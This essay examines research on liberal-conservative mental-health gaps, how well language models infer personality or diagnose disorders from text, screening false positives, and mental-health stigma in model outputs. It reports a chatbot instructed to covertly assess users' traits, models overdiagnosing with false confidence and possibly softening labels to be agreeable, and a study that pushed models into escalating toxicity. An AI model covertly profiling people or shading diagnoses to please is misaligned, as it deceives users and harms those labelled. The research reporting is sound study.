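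Steven Ludeke noticed the problem as a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, because the results contradicted the many other papers he had just read on socially desirable answers. The team behind the 2012 paper found the codebook error only after going back to the original copies of the data. *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* (2016) said the coding was "exactly reversed". The same codebook had affected three other papers. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015) explained in *Correction* that in one of them, higher values stood for more liberal attitudes.

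The authors maintained that their conclusion about causes still held, because reversing a scale changes the direction of a correlation but not its size. In The College Fix's article *Scholar shrugs off research mistake*, Verhulst called the correction "quite minor". Retraction Watch asked the statistician Andrew Gelman for an outside opinion, and he said the paper's causal analysis made no sense to him.

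By then other researchers had cited the 2012 paper 45 times and a 2010 paper with the same error 34 times. Some of them probably cared only about the causal argument. But Ludeke said the correlations were among the largest ever reported between personality and politics, and that authors had repeatedly interpreted them in the wrong direction. The error may have survived so long because the team expected the mistaken result. The 2012 paper had predicted that high psychoticism would go with conservative views, especially on military matters.

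The corrected result links liberal views to "psychoticism", the psychologist Hans Eysenck's name for a trait that includes tough-mindedness, impulsivity and risk-taking. It does not mean that liberals are psychotic, and the 2012 paper warned that a high score was not a diagnosis of psychosis or psychopathy. One item on Eysenck's questionnaire asks whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with. A social liberal is more likely to say yes, so the correlation may partly come from measuring the same opinion twice.

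Studies of psychopathy, a separate trait, do not consistently link it to either side. *Political Hearts of Darkness* describes research by Peter Jonason in which psychopathy was associated with liberalism among Texas students and, on a different questionnaire, with conservatism in an online sample. A language model's training text probably includes articles that link Eysenck's trait to opposite political views, so a model asked about the trait should give the corrected direction and explain the name.

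### The gap in American surveys

The better evidence for a difference comes from people's ratings of their own mental health. In autumn 2022, 59,710 American adults rated theirs as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor in the Cooperative Election Study, an online survey. In *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?*, Schaffner, Hershewe and colleagues (2025) estimated that very conservative people scored about 19 points higher than very liberal people on a 100-point scale.

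In *What explains the liberal-conservative happiness gap?*, Silver used the same survey to calculate average mental health ratings of 53 for liberals and 68 for conservatives, on a scale where 50 is "good" and 75 is "very good". The average liberal therefore rated their mental health as slightly better than good, which is hard to describe as mass illness. The groups differed more at the extremes. Among people who rated their mental health as poor, 45 per cent were liberals and 19 per cent were conservatives.

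Teenagers show a similar pattern. The epidemiologist Catherine Gimbrone and her colleagues analysed answers from more than 85,000 American school students between 2005 and 2018. Thompson (2025) recounts in *Why Are Liberals More Depressed?* that liberal girls reported more depressive feelings than conservative girls, and that liberal girls whose parents had no college degree had the worst scores. American Affairs' *How to Understand the Well-Being Gap between Liberals and Conservatives* adds that liberal students scored worse in every year of the study and that the gap grew from 2012. The scores come from a questionnaire about feelings, and nobody interviewed the students to see whether they met the criteria for depression.

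The gap is much smaller in research that covers more countries and other measures. *The relationship between right-wing ideological attitudes and psychological well-being* (Onraet, Van Hiel and Dhont, 2013) combined 97 samples with a total of 69,221 participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, right-wing attitudes correlated −.02 with positive emotion, .05 with negative emotion and −.02 with self-esteem, none of them statistically significant. The correlation with life satisfaction was .06 overall and .09 in North America. The analysis left out depression and other clinical conditions, so although it shows that the two sides feel about equally well, it doesn't show whether they have equal rates of disorder.

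### "Mental health" and "mood"

Schaffner and colleagues suspected that the words "mental health" were causing some of the gap. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 500 American adults to rate their mental health and another 500 to rate their "overall mood", with the same five answer options.

Among those asked about mental health, conservatives were almost 11 percentage points more likely than liberals to answer "excellent" or "very good", and 12 points less likely to answer "fair" or "poor". Among those asked about mood, conservatives were slightly less likely than liberals to give a very positive answer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Thompson overstates this result when he writes that the typical conservative was in a worse mood than the typical liberal.

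Both conservatives and liberals contributed to the change. Sixty-four per cent of conservatives gave their mental health one of the top two ratings, but only 49 per cent rated their mood that highly. Among liberals, 26 per cent rated their mental health as fair or poor, while 17 per cent rated their mood that low. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that some conservatives see poor mental health as weakness and so overrate their own, while some liberals have learned to describe ordinary distress in clinical terms. If so, neither group's answers would reliably show how many of its members are ill.

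In *Does Depression Fall Along Partisan Lines?*, the political scientist Nick Beauchamp tells Stening that mental illness carries more stigma on the right, so polls should undercount it there. The corrected findings of Verhulst and colleagues fit this, since the conservatives in their data were more inclined to give socially desirable answers and scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. Other researchers have found that liberal politicians smile more intensely in photographs and that liberals on Twitter use more positive words, although a smile for a camera is weak evidence of happiness.

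But someone can be mentally healthy and still be in a foul mood after a bad day, so conservatives may cope better over the long term while feeling no better on a given evening. Schaffner and colleagues say their experiment cannot rule this out. With 500 people per question, including moderates, it could also have missed a modest gap in mood. A stronger test would give people of all parties the same diagnostic interview, with interviewers who did not know how they voted.

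### Age, religion and lost elections

American conservatives are also older on average, more often married and more religious than liberals, all of which are associated with better self-rated mental health. When Schaffner and colleagues controlled for more than two dozen such factors, including income, job loss and recent divorce, the 19-point gap fell to 11 points. The strongest predictors of a low rating included being the victim of a crime, visiting an emergency room and being unable to cover an unexpected $400 bill.

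Silver's breakdown shows how much these factors matter and how much they leave unexplained:

| Comparison in the 2022 survey | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 | 68 |
| Catholics | 61 | 69 |
| People who never had children | 48 | 63 |
| Older liberals and young conservatives | 64 | 58 |
| Liberal men and conservative women | 58 | 66 |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is about half as large among Catholics as it is overall, and older liberals rate their mental health higher than young conservatives do. Sex explains less of the gap, because conservative women score higher than liberal men. These comparisons don't show what causes what. Going to church may protect people from depression, but depressed people may stop going to church. Beauchamp says an experiment could settle whether beliefs matter by persuading some people to become more liberal and others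 more conservative, then following both groups for five years, but he doubts that anyone could do it.

Political events also change how people feel. For *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Stavrova and colleagues (2026) questioned 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the vote to 16 weeks after it. Before the election, the correlation between voting for Trump and feeling sad, scared or angry was −.13, meaning that his voters felt slightly better. Just after the result it was −.64, and 16 weeks later it was −.40. Harris voters trusted institutions more than Trump voters did before the election, but less afterwards.

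*Election and Subjective Well-Being* (Kim, Kim and Rho, 2025) used daily data from a federal health survey and found that well-being fell after the same election, mostly among women, non-white people, city dwellers and the more educated. Ordinary sadness at losing an election is not a disorder, but someone who measured well-being only in November 2024, when most Democrats had just lost, might have concluded that they were a uniquely distressed group.

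Elections can't explain the whole gap, though. A Democrat was president during the 2022 survey, and conservatives have reported more happiness than liberals since 1972, under presidents of both parties. Onraet and colleagues also compared American samples collected under Democratic and Republican presidents and found no significant difference in how right-wing attitudes related to life satisfaction or self-esteem.

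Depression is sometimes associated with support for the right. Thompson describes a study by Matthew Baum and his colleagues in which people with more depressive symptoms supported Trump more in 2024, largely because depressed Democrats had moved toward him. Joe Biden's approval exceeded his disapproval by 43 points among the least depressed Democrats, but by only nine among the most depressed. Baum told Thompson that the finding was a correlation. He guesses that unhappy people blame the institutions in charge and become more open to a populist.

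Some real difference in distress probably remains, especially among young people, but nobody yet knows how large it is. *Political mental health is distinct from mental health* points out that some studies measure anxiety or depression and others measure distress about politics, which makes their results hard to combine.

### Authoritarianism and the researchers' own politics

Earlier researchers suspected the opposite. Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published *The Authoritarian Personality* in 1950 to explain the appeal of fascism. Their questionnaire, the F scale, measured traits such as submission to authority, conventional morality and hostility to rule-breakers. They regarded high scorers as psychologically damaged and full of fear, shame and aggression. The draft article about Barry Goldwater in *Fact* magazine used this personality type to attack him during his campaign.

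The weak correlations that Onraet and colleagues found give the theory little support. The review *Are Right-Wing Adherents Mentally Troubled?* similarly concludes that people with right-wing attitudes feel threatened by problems in society but have relatively normal mental lives.

Critics of the F scale pointed out that agreement with any item counted as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read got high scores. The sociologist Edward Shils objected in 1954 that Adorno's team had looked for authoritarians only on the right, although communists could be just as submissive to their party. Robert Altemeyer, a Canadian psychologist, later built a better scale of right-wing authoritarianism. When he looked for left-wing authoritarians in the 1990s, he found hardly any.

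Thomas Costello and his colleagues did find left-wing authoritarians. In 2022 they published six studies, with more than 7,000 participants, that asked about ideas such as overthrowing the established order by force and silencing right-wing speakers. People who agreed shared many traits with right-wing authoritarians, though they were less dogmatic and more prone to negative emotions. Altemeyer and Costello got different results partly because they asked about different opinions, and a scale built from one side's vocabulary will mostly detect extremists on that side.

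In 2003 John Jost and his colleagues proposed a theory of conservatism as "motivated cognition", replacing accounts that treated it as a sign of psychological damage. They argued that conservatism appeals to people partly because it helps them manage uncertainty and threat, and said explicitly that this did not make it pathological. When Jost and colleagues (2017) pooled later research, they found correlations of .12 to .31 between conservatism and seeing the world as threatening, but no reliable link with fear of death. Much of the evidence in this field comes from adults who answer personality and political questions in one sitting, so it cannot show whether their personality traits or their political views came first.

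Most social psychologists are on the left, and critics say this shapes what they study and how they explain it. The research on happiness gives these critics some support. In 2008 Jaime Napier and Jost argued that conservatives are happier because they rationalize inequality. In 2012 Barry Schlenker and his colleagues credited conservatives' religious faith, moral clarity and stronger sense of control over their lives. Both explain the same gap, but only the first explanation makes happiness sound like a fault. Commentators on the right similarly make distress sound like a fault when they treat liberals' unhappiness as a product of bad ideas. As Beauchamp points out, a liberal could accept that liberal beliefs cause unhappiness and reply that the world needs people who are concerned about it.

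A researcher's politics don't make a result false, and left-leaning academics published much of the evidence that conservatives are happier. But a model that reports these studies should keep the finding separate from its explanation. It can also suggest that someone who attributes conservatives' happiness to denial consider whether they would explain liberals' happiness the same way.

### What a small average difference means

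Suppose that two political groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations on a measure of distress. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average, so the two averages are a fifth of that spread apart. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, two formulas describe how much the groups have in common:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.1) ≈ 92%

chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 56%

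Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average distress will be the more distressed of the two 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is realistic, since the North American correlation of .09 with life satisfaction corresponds to about 0.18. Silver's gap of 15 points is probably larger. Assuming that individual scores in that survey had a standard deviation of 30 points, d would be 0.5, the overlap would be 80 per cent, and a random member of the higher-scoring group would have a 64 per cent chance of scoring above a random member of the other. The largest difference in this research, about 1.7 standard deviations in negative emotion,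 was measured just after the 2024 election and is the one that ordinary disappointment explains best. The overlap in that case was only 40 per cent.

A small difference between group averages produces a larger relative difference at the extremes. If d is 0.2, about 14 per cent of the higher-scoring group will exceed a cut-off that 10 per cent of the lower-scoring group exceed. That gap would matter to a health service planning for millions of people, but about 86 per cent of the higher-scoring group would still fall below the cut-off.

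These studies therefore support statements about averages if they name the measure. A model can say that American liberals rated their mental health lower than conservatives did in 2022, that differences in age, religion and circumstances account for about 40 per cent of the gap, and that the gap disappeared in an experiment that asked about mood. It can't conclude that "liberals are mentally ill", because most liberals don't report poor mental health and a self-rating is not a diagnosis. A higher rate of depression among a party's voters also wouldn't show that the party is wrong about an issue such as taxes.

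The group averages are almost useless for judging the brother-in-law with the thirty posts. Knowing how he votes might raise the estimated chance that he is distressed from 10 to 14 per cent, but his family would learn far more by asking him how he has been sleeping. A model that flagged everyone in the group with the higher rate as distressed would be wrong for 86 per cent of the people it flagged, and it would miss every distressed person who votes the other way.

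## How well language models infer personality and disorder from text

Unlike his party's average, the brother-in-law's thirty posts are at least evidence about him. A model could use them to guess how other people see him, estimate how he would score on a personality questionnaire, or diagnose a disorder. Researchers have tested models on all three tasks, and the models did best at guessing how other people see someone, which reveals the least about that person's mind.

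### Reputation and personality

Psychologists often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate 226 public figures on these traits. Its ratings correlated with the average ratings from 600 people, each of whom judged up to ten figures, at between .76 for openness and .87 for agreeableness. Individual raters' scores correlated .56 to .66 with the average, so ChatGPT-4 predicted the average rating better than a single rater did.

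The prompt asked ChatGPT-4 how far "most people" would agree with statements such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic". The model had learned from the same sort of news stories, books and posts that shape people's impressions, and Cao and Kosinski acknowledge that this material may not reflect what the figures are really like. ChatGPT-4 placed the Zodiac Killer, a murderer nobody has ever identified, among the ten least extraverted of the 226 figures, a score that can only reflect his reputation.

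An earlier experiment shows how much of a public figure's reputation reflects how much people like them. GPT-3, an older model, represents a name as a list of 12,288 numbers that reflect how people use the name in text. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) used these numbers to predict the public's ratings of public figures' personalities. The predictions correlated .78 to .88 with the ratings after correction for noise in the ratings. When the researchers controlled for demographics and for how much people liked each figure, the correlations fell to between .53 and .70. How much raters liked a figure correlated .89 with how agreeable they thought the figure was, and .75 with how emotionally stable they thought the figure was.

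The halo effect is a serious problem for political questions, because people who dislike a senator tend to see him as unstable too, and a model trained on their posts can learn to repeat that judgment. A model trained on the American press of 1972 might have predicted quite accurately that people thought Martha Mitchell was delusional, although she was not. Cao and Kosinski note that predictions of how the public sees someone reflect the period of the training data, so a model could keep repeating a reputation after the public had changed its mind.

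### Estimating someone's traits

To test whether a model can assess a person, researchers need a score from that person to compare with the model's. They usually use a self-report questionnaire with a record of reliability.

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, analysed conversations in which 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Afterwards the participants completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4 estimated their scores from the transcripts. The researchers had given the chatbot one of three instructions:

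| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Find out the user's Big Five traits without revealing it | .443 |
| Get to know the user | .218 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .117 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which was about 20 per cent in the first version of the experiment and about 1 per cent in the last. Both versions used the same model, so most of the difference presumably came from the questions it asked. Participants found the covert assessment as pleasant and natural as the ordinary getting-to-know-you chat, which is a privacy concern.

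A later study of models newer than GPT-4 had no more encouraging results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) started with 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. It kept the 518 people who had also completed a valid ten-item questionnaire in the same session. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model estimated the questionnaire scores from the transcripts.

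The highest correlation between the three models' estimates and people's own answers on any single item was .27, for "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was .25, for conscientiousness. All three models' estimates for "is outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with people's answers. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, stayed below .10. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not make their trait estimates more accurate.

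Yet the answers were very consistent. When the researchers gave the same interviews to another model, GPT-4o Mini, three times, its trait scores had reliabilities between .81 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect repeatability. Getting the same answer each time shows only that a chatbot is consistent, but a user who asks about his brother-in-law on three different days may well take it as confirmation that the answer is right.

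Some of the weakness may come from the study's design. Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and filler phrases before giving the text to the models, which may have removed useful clues. The questionnaire had only two items for each trait, and people don't always describe themselves accurately. Larger models might also do better. But the interviews, in which people answered standard questions about their own lives, were far better material than most users have. When GPT-4o Mini was given an excerpt of only about 100 words, most correlations fell below .06. Thirty posts may contain more text, but they are mostly about an election.

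In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded that models can be useful aids under controlled conditions, but did not think models could replace validated tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high.

### Diagnosing from written cases

In January 2026 the news site PsyPost reported that chatbots tend to diagnose too many mental disorders (Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). In the study it described, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o case stories from a book that accompanies the American diagnostic manual, and asked for the diagnoses (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*). Dolan reports that there were 93 stories,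 some of which the team used only to refine its prompts.

GPT-4o did best. It found 76.7 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4 per cent of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

The team then replaced the direct request for a diagnosis with yes-or-no questions based on the decision trees in a professional handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. Each answer determined the next question. The share of the model's diagnoses that were correct rose to 65.3 per cent, while the share of true diagnoses that it found fell slightly to 70.9 per cent. The trees helped mainly by making the model rule out other diagnoses, a step that people tend to skip when they match a politician to a list of criteria.

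Newer models overdiagnose less. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with 106 cases, tested two models each from OpenAI and Google. Between 53 and 78 per cent of the diagnoses were correct, depending on the model and the method. OpenAI's o3-pro, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, got the best result when the researchers also made it compare its diagnoses in pairs and drop any diagnosis if another explained the case better.

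One of the 106 patients had no disorder, and every model diagnosed one anyway. The prompt made this mistake more likely by describing each patient as having "one or more" psychiatric diagnoses. The extra check couldn't correct it, because it compared two diagnoses at a time and always kept at least one. The question "What's wrong with him?" also presupposes a disorder, as did the letter in which *Fact* magazine told psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater's "two nervous breakdowns". A model needs to treat "nothing, as far as these posts show" as a possible answer before it starts looking for symptoms.

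Personality disorders are the diagnoses users most often want for politicians. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models and six experienced clinicians the transcripts of seven Polish life-story interviews. Three of the speakers had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was a healthy volunteer. The two Gemini Pro models, the best in the study, averaged 65 per cent across diagnosis and severity ratings, compared with 44 per cent for the clinicians.

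The models recognized borderline disorder 98 per cent of the time, but also diagnosed it in people who didn't have it. They identified narcissistic disorder in only 3.5 per cent of the readings where it was the right answer, compared with 33 per cent for the clinicians. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoided the word because "narcissist" is an insult and their training rewards agreeable answers. The models did detect serious problems in many of these patients, since they rated severity better than the clinicians did.

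The people in the interviews were talking about themselves, so a model may have avoided a harsh label because it would be rude to the speaker. If so, it may be less reluctant to apply one to a senator a user complains about, since the agreeable answer is then to accept the complaint. The study didn't test this, and seven interviews are too few to settle much about either disorder.

The models were also more confident than the clinicians, who chose "guessing" for 19 per cent of their diagnoses, while no model ever chose it. Several clinicians wrote that the transcript didn't contain enough information, but no model withheld a diagnosis for that reason. The clinicians had good reason for doubt, since their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of .11). They were working from a life story of 50 to 70 minutes, and a rally speech or a batch of posts would give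 them much less information.

### What an examination adds

Models do considerably better when they have a clinical examination to work from. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), ten models read the transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms and signs. Measured against an expert panel's ratings, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached an accuracy of .72, better than about 64 per cent of the 108 early-career clinicians who watched full recordings of the same interviews.

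In this study the models were more cautious than the clinicians, who tended to infer symptoms that weren't present. The models more often marked an item "not assessable", even when the text could settle it. They did this for 19.4 per cent of such items, compared with 11.4 per cent for the clinicians. The rating form offered "not assessable" for each item, whereas Drożdż and colleagues had asked an open question about the diagnosis. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a model may be more likely to give no judgement when the request explicitly allows it.

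The most impressive diagnostic results come from general medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which it also described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, weighing the cost of each test against what it might reveal.

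MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36 per cent. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that there were 304 cases and that physicians without references scored 22 per cent. On emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent. The system's accuracy is remarkable, but the study doesn't show that it beats the best human care, because the physicians were generalists and a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

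That score is very weak evidence of how well the same system would judge a politician from his speeches. MAI-DxO could ask about symptoms and order scans and get answers, which it could not do with only a speech to go on. The journal's patients were also all ill, so the system only had to work out what they had, whereas most people with heated opinions have no disorder.

The psychiatric studies used different models and covered different illnesses, so the gap between 83 per cent and GPT-4o's 40 per cent doesn't measure the value of an examination. The chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues comes closer to measuring it, because it used the same model throughout. GPT-4's estimates correlated almost four times as strongly with people's questionnaires when it could ask about their personalities as when it only answered their requests.

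Better models will probably narrow some of these gaps. The Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) attributes much of MAI-DxO's improvement to stronger underlying models. A stronger model may also infer more from thirty posts than GPT-4.1 Mini would. But if the brother-in-law started a new medication last month and never mentioned it online, no model will be able to infer that from his opinions about the election.

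### Screening a million accounts

A model applied to a whole population can make many errors. Suppose a company runs a classifier over one million people's social media accounts to find those with a condition that 2 per cent of them have. The classifier catches 80 per cent of those who have it and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't. It would flag 16,000 people who have the condition and 98,000 who don't.

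| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
| Cleared | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 114,000 flags are right, or about 14 per cent. The other 98,000 are false positives, people flagged with a condition that they don't have. The classifier makes a mistake about only one healthy person in ten, but there are 49 healthy people for every person with the condition. The general formula is:

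share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c))

Here b is the base rate, the share of the population with the condition. The classifier correctly identifies a share s of the people who have it and a share c of those who don't.

An error rate of one in ten is a reasonable assumption. The 16 models that Drożdż and colleagues tested each read the healthy volunteer's interview three times, and diagnosed a disorder in about one reading out of eight. That is only one volunteer, but the models had a full interview to work from. If the company built a classifier that cleared 99 per cent of healthy people, 62 per cent of its flags would be right, but it would still wrongly flag 9,800 people.

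The base rate has just as large an effect. If 20 per cent of a group had the condition, two in three of the original classifier's flags would be correct. This is why results from teaching cases, where nearly every patient has a disorder, look much better than results from the public would. Sarma and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to groups where illness is rare, such as internet users who diagnose themselves.

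A family may have good reason to start from a figure above 2 per cent, for example because the brother-in-law has stopped sleeping, but that reason has to come from something other than his posts. If his relatives worry because of what he wrote, and then ask a model to judge the same writing, they count the same evidence twice.

### How the errors could fall on one side

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked language models to diagnose politicians or partisans, so nobody knows how often models diagnose one side more readily than the other, or which side that is. A model could have a good average score and still be politically biased.

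Suppose, again for illustration, that the million accounts are split equally between two parties and that exactly 2 per cent of each party has the condition. The classifier detects 80 per cent of the cases in both parties, but it correctly clears 95 per cent of people without the condition in Party A and only 85 per cent in Party B.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10,000 | 10,000 |
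| Flagged correctly | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged wrongly | 24,500 | 73,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 10% |

Across both parties, the classifier still flags 16,000 people correctly and 98,000 wrongly, so its overall accuracy looks the same as before. But it now flags two and a half times as many people in Party B as in Party A. Someone who published each party's total could claim that Party B was far sicker, although the two parties are equally healthy.

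Differences in vocabulary could produce this result. *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (Pendse, Rochford and colleagues, 2025) matched 8,916 Republican users of Reddit's mental health forums with 8,916 similar Democrats. Democrats used more clinical language, and words such as "ADHD", "diagnosis", "dose" and "psychiatrist" stood out in their posts. Words such as "god", "dad", "jobs" and "married" stood out in Republicans' posts, as did "OCD". A classifier that relied on clinical words would probably flag too many healthy Democrats and miss Republicans who were just as distressed but described their distress as trouble at work or at home.

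Other cues could push the errors in the opposite direction. In Cao and Kosinski's work with GPT-3, "conservative" ranked as the adjective most typical of low openness among 525 candidates, followed by "narrow-minded", "closed-minded" and "corrupt". This partly reflects the trait itself, since openness includes a taste for the new and unconventional. But a model that associates a political label with insults may judge people with that label more harshly. The direction of the bias could therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the condition being assessed.

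Political anger can also mislead a classifier. Pendse and colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats used more angry words than similar users who didn't post in political forums. A classifier that treated anger as a symptom would flag politically active people of every kind, and in the weeks after an election it would flag mostly supporters of the losing side.

Deleting party names from the posts would not solve the problem, because the remaining words still give clues to a person's politics. Developers would need to measure error rates separately for each party, using diagnoses that clinicians had made in person without knowing how anyone voted. In a comparable check of their chatbot experiment, Peters and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy by gender, age, race, education and income, but they did not check party. In a single conversation, a user can try a cruder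 test by changing the politics in the description and keeping details such as the sleeplessness, the spending or the fear of the neighbours. If the suggested diagnosis changes, the model was responding to the politics.

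## Stigma in model output and public replies by Grok

A diagnosis used as a political insult harms both its target and the people who have the condition. A language model can add to both harms in a private conversation or in a public reply, such as those Grok posts on the social network X.

### The people a clinical insult harms

The label gives others a reason to stop listening to the person labelled. In *Using Twitter to Examine Stigma Against People With Dementia During COVID-19*, Bacsu, Fraser and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,743 tweets from 2020. They had tried to filter out tweets that named Donald Trump or Joe Biden, but many of the remaining tweets used dementia to ridicule one of the two. Some writers meant that the candidate couldn't do the job. Others said "You must have dementia" to someone they were arguing with, instead of answering the argument.

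This also harms people who have dementia. Bacsu and colleagues review research that links stigma to depression, social isolation and late diagnosis. A late diagnosis leaves less time to plan and to start treatment. *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels among health professionals* describes how stigma discourages people with mental disorders from seeking help and staying in treatment. These findings concern stigma from every source, so they don't show how much political insults add to it.

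Polite clinical language can also be stigmatizing. In *Investigating mental health service user views of stigma on Twitter during COVID-19*, people who use mental health services gave their views on the wording of tweets. Almost all objected to "psycho" in any context, and they generally also found it stigmatizing when someone used an official term to diagnose a person inappropriately. They minded less when people used such words about themselves. A model that avoids "psycho" but writes that a senator "shows clear signs of bipolar disorder" may therefore still offend people who have bipolar disorder.

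### Stigma in multiple-choice answers

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a test that sociologists had designed for the American public. Each question followed a vignette, a short description of a fictional person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only "daily troubles". In one vignette, John has felt flat and heavy for two weeks, can't sleep and has pulled away from his family. The researchers wrote 72 versions of the vignettes, varying the person's gender, race and education, and asked 14 questions about each.

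To measure stigma, some questions asked whether the model would be willing to live next door to the person, work closely with them or have them marry into the family, and how likely the person was to be violent. The researchers counted unwillingness or an expectation of violence as a stigmatizing answer. GPT-4o gave such answers 38 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Meta models, gave them 75 per cent of the time. The figures rose to 43 and 79 per cent for alcohol dependence. Four of the five models showed significantly more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression, and none showed any toward the person with daily troubles.

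The marriage question is a doubtful test, because a model has no family and a caring relative might also hesitate over a suitor who is drinking heavily. The violence question is more relevant to politics. Llama 3.1 405B almost always answered that the person with schizophrenia was likely to do something violent, although the question was about one particular person. If a model makes that association and also agrees that a politician "sounds schizophrenic", its reply implies that the politician is dangerous.

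Larger models did no better overall. Llama 3.1 405B gave stigmatizing answers more often than the 70B version, though less often than the 8B version. GPT-4o did better than the 405B and 8B models, but not significantly better than the older Llama 2 70B. All five had also received instructions based on guidelines for good therapy, including one not to stigmatize, and these mostly reduced stigma or left it unchanged. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced every model in the study, so the percentages don't describe today's chatbots. Moore and colleagues also caution that survey answers may not predict what a model does in conversation.

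### Stigma in written reasoning

A model can choose the accepting answer for a bad reason. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write out their reasoning before answering the same kind of question, and added vignettes about borderline personality disorder, eating disorders, bipolar disorder and psychosis. Two clinical psychologists listed stigmatizing patterns, such as assuming someone is dangerous or incompetent, and Claude Opus 4.5 then tagged these patterns in every model's reasoning.

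In one example, a model was willing to have Mary, who is depressed, marry into the family because depression "is treatable". A multiple-choice test would count this answer as free of stigma, but the reasoning implies that a chronic illness would justify rejecting her. In all eight models, the researchers found much more stigma in the reasoning than in the final answers. They saw no model identify a stereotype as unfounded and drop it on clinical grounds. Models usually kept the stereotype and cited something else that outweighed it.

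The results for "daily troubles" are the most relevant to the brother-in-law's posts. Moore and colleagues had found no stigma in this category, but most of the models now treated ordinary worry, sadness or bad sleep as signs of illness. Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags over 42 answers about these vignettes, and other models received between 40 and 58. Models did this more often when the prompt told them to act as an expert therapist. A user who writes "You are a leading psychologist, tell me what's wrong with him" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks what the posts say.

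The total counts are harder to interpret. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder received some of the most tags, mainly because models called the described behaviour symptomatic, but the researchers had written those vignettes to describe symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 graded its own reasoning as well as the other models', so its good result needs checking by another judge, although its grades closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 100 examples. The study came from BetterHelp, which sells online therapy and has a commercial interest in how chatbots compare with therapists. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models in the study, and the others, from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, date from 2025 or earlier.

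### Attack narratives

In both experiments, researchers asked models directly about people with mental disorders. Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, studied whether a model would attack such people when nobody had mentioned them. They used text from an earlier study by two of them and other colleagues. For that study, the researchers gave models a sentence such as "[group] are nice people" and asked for a more toxic version, then kept asking each model to make its own last reply more toxic until it refused or repeated itself. The starting groups were 1,266 religions, nationalities and ethnic groups.

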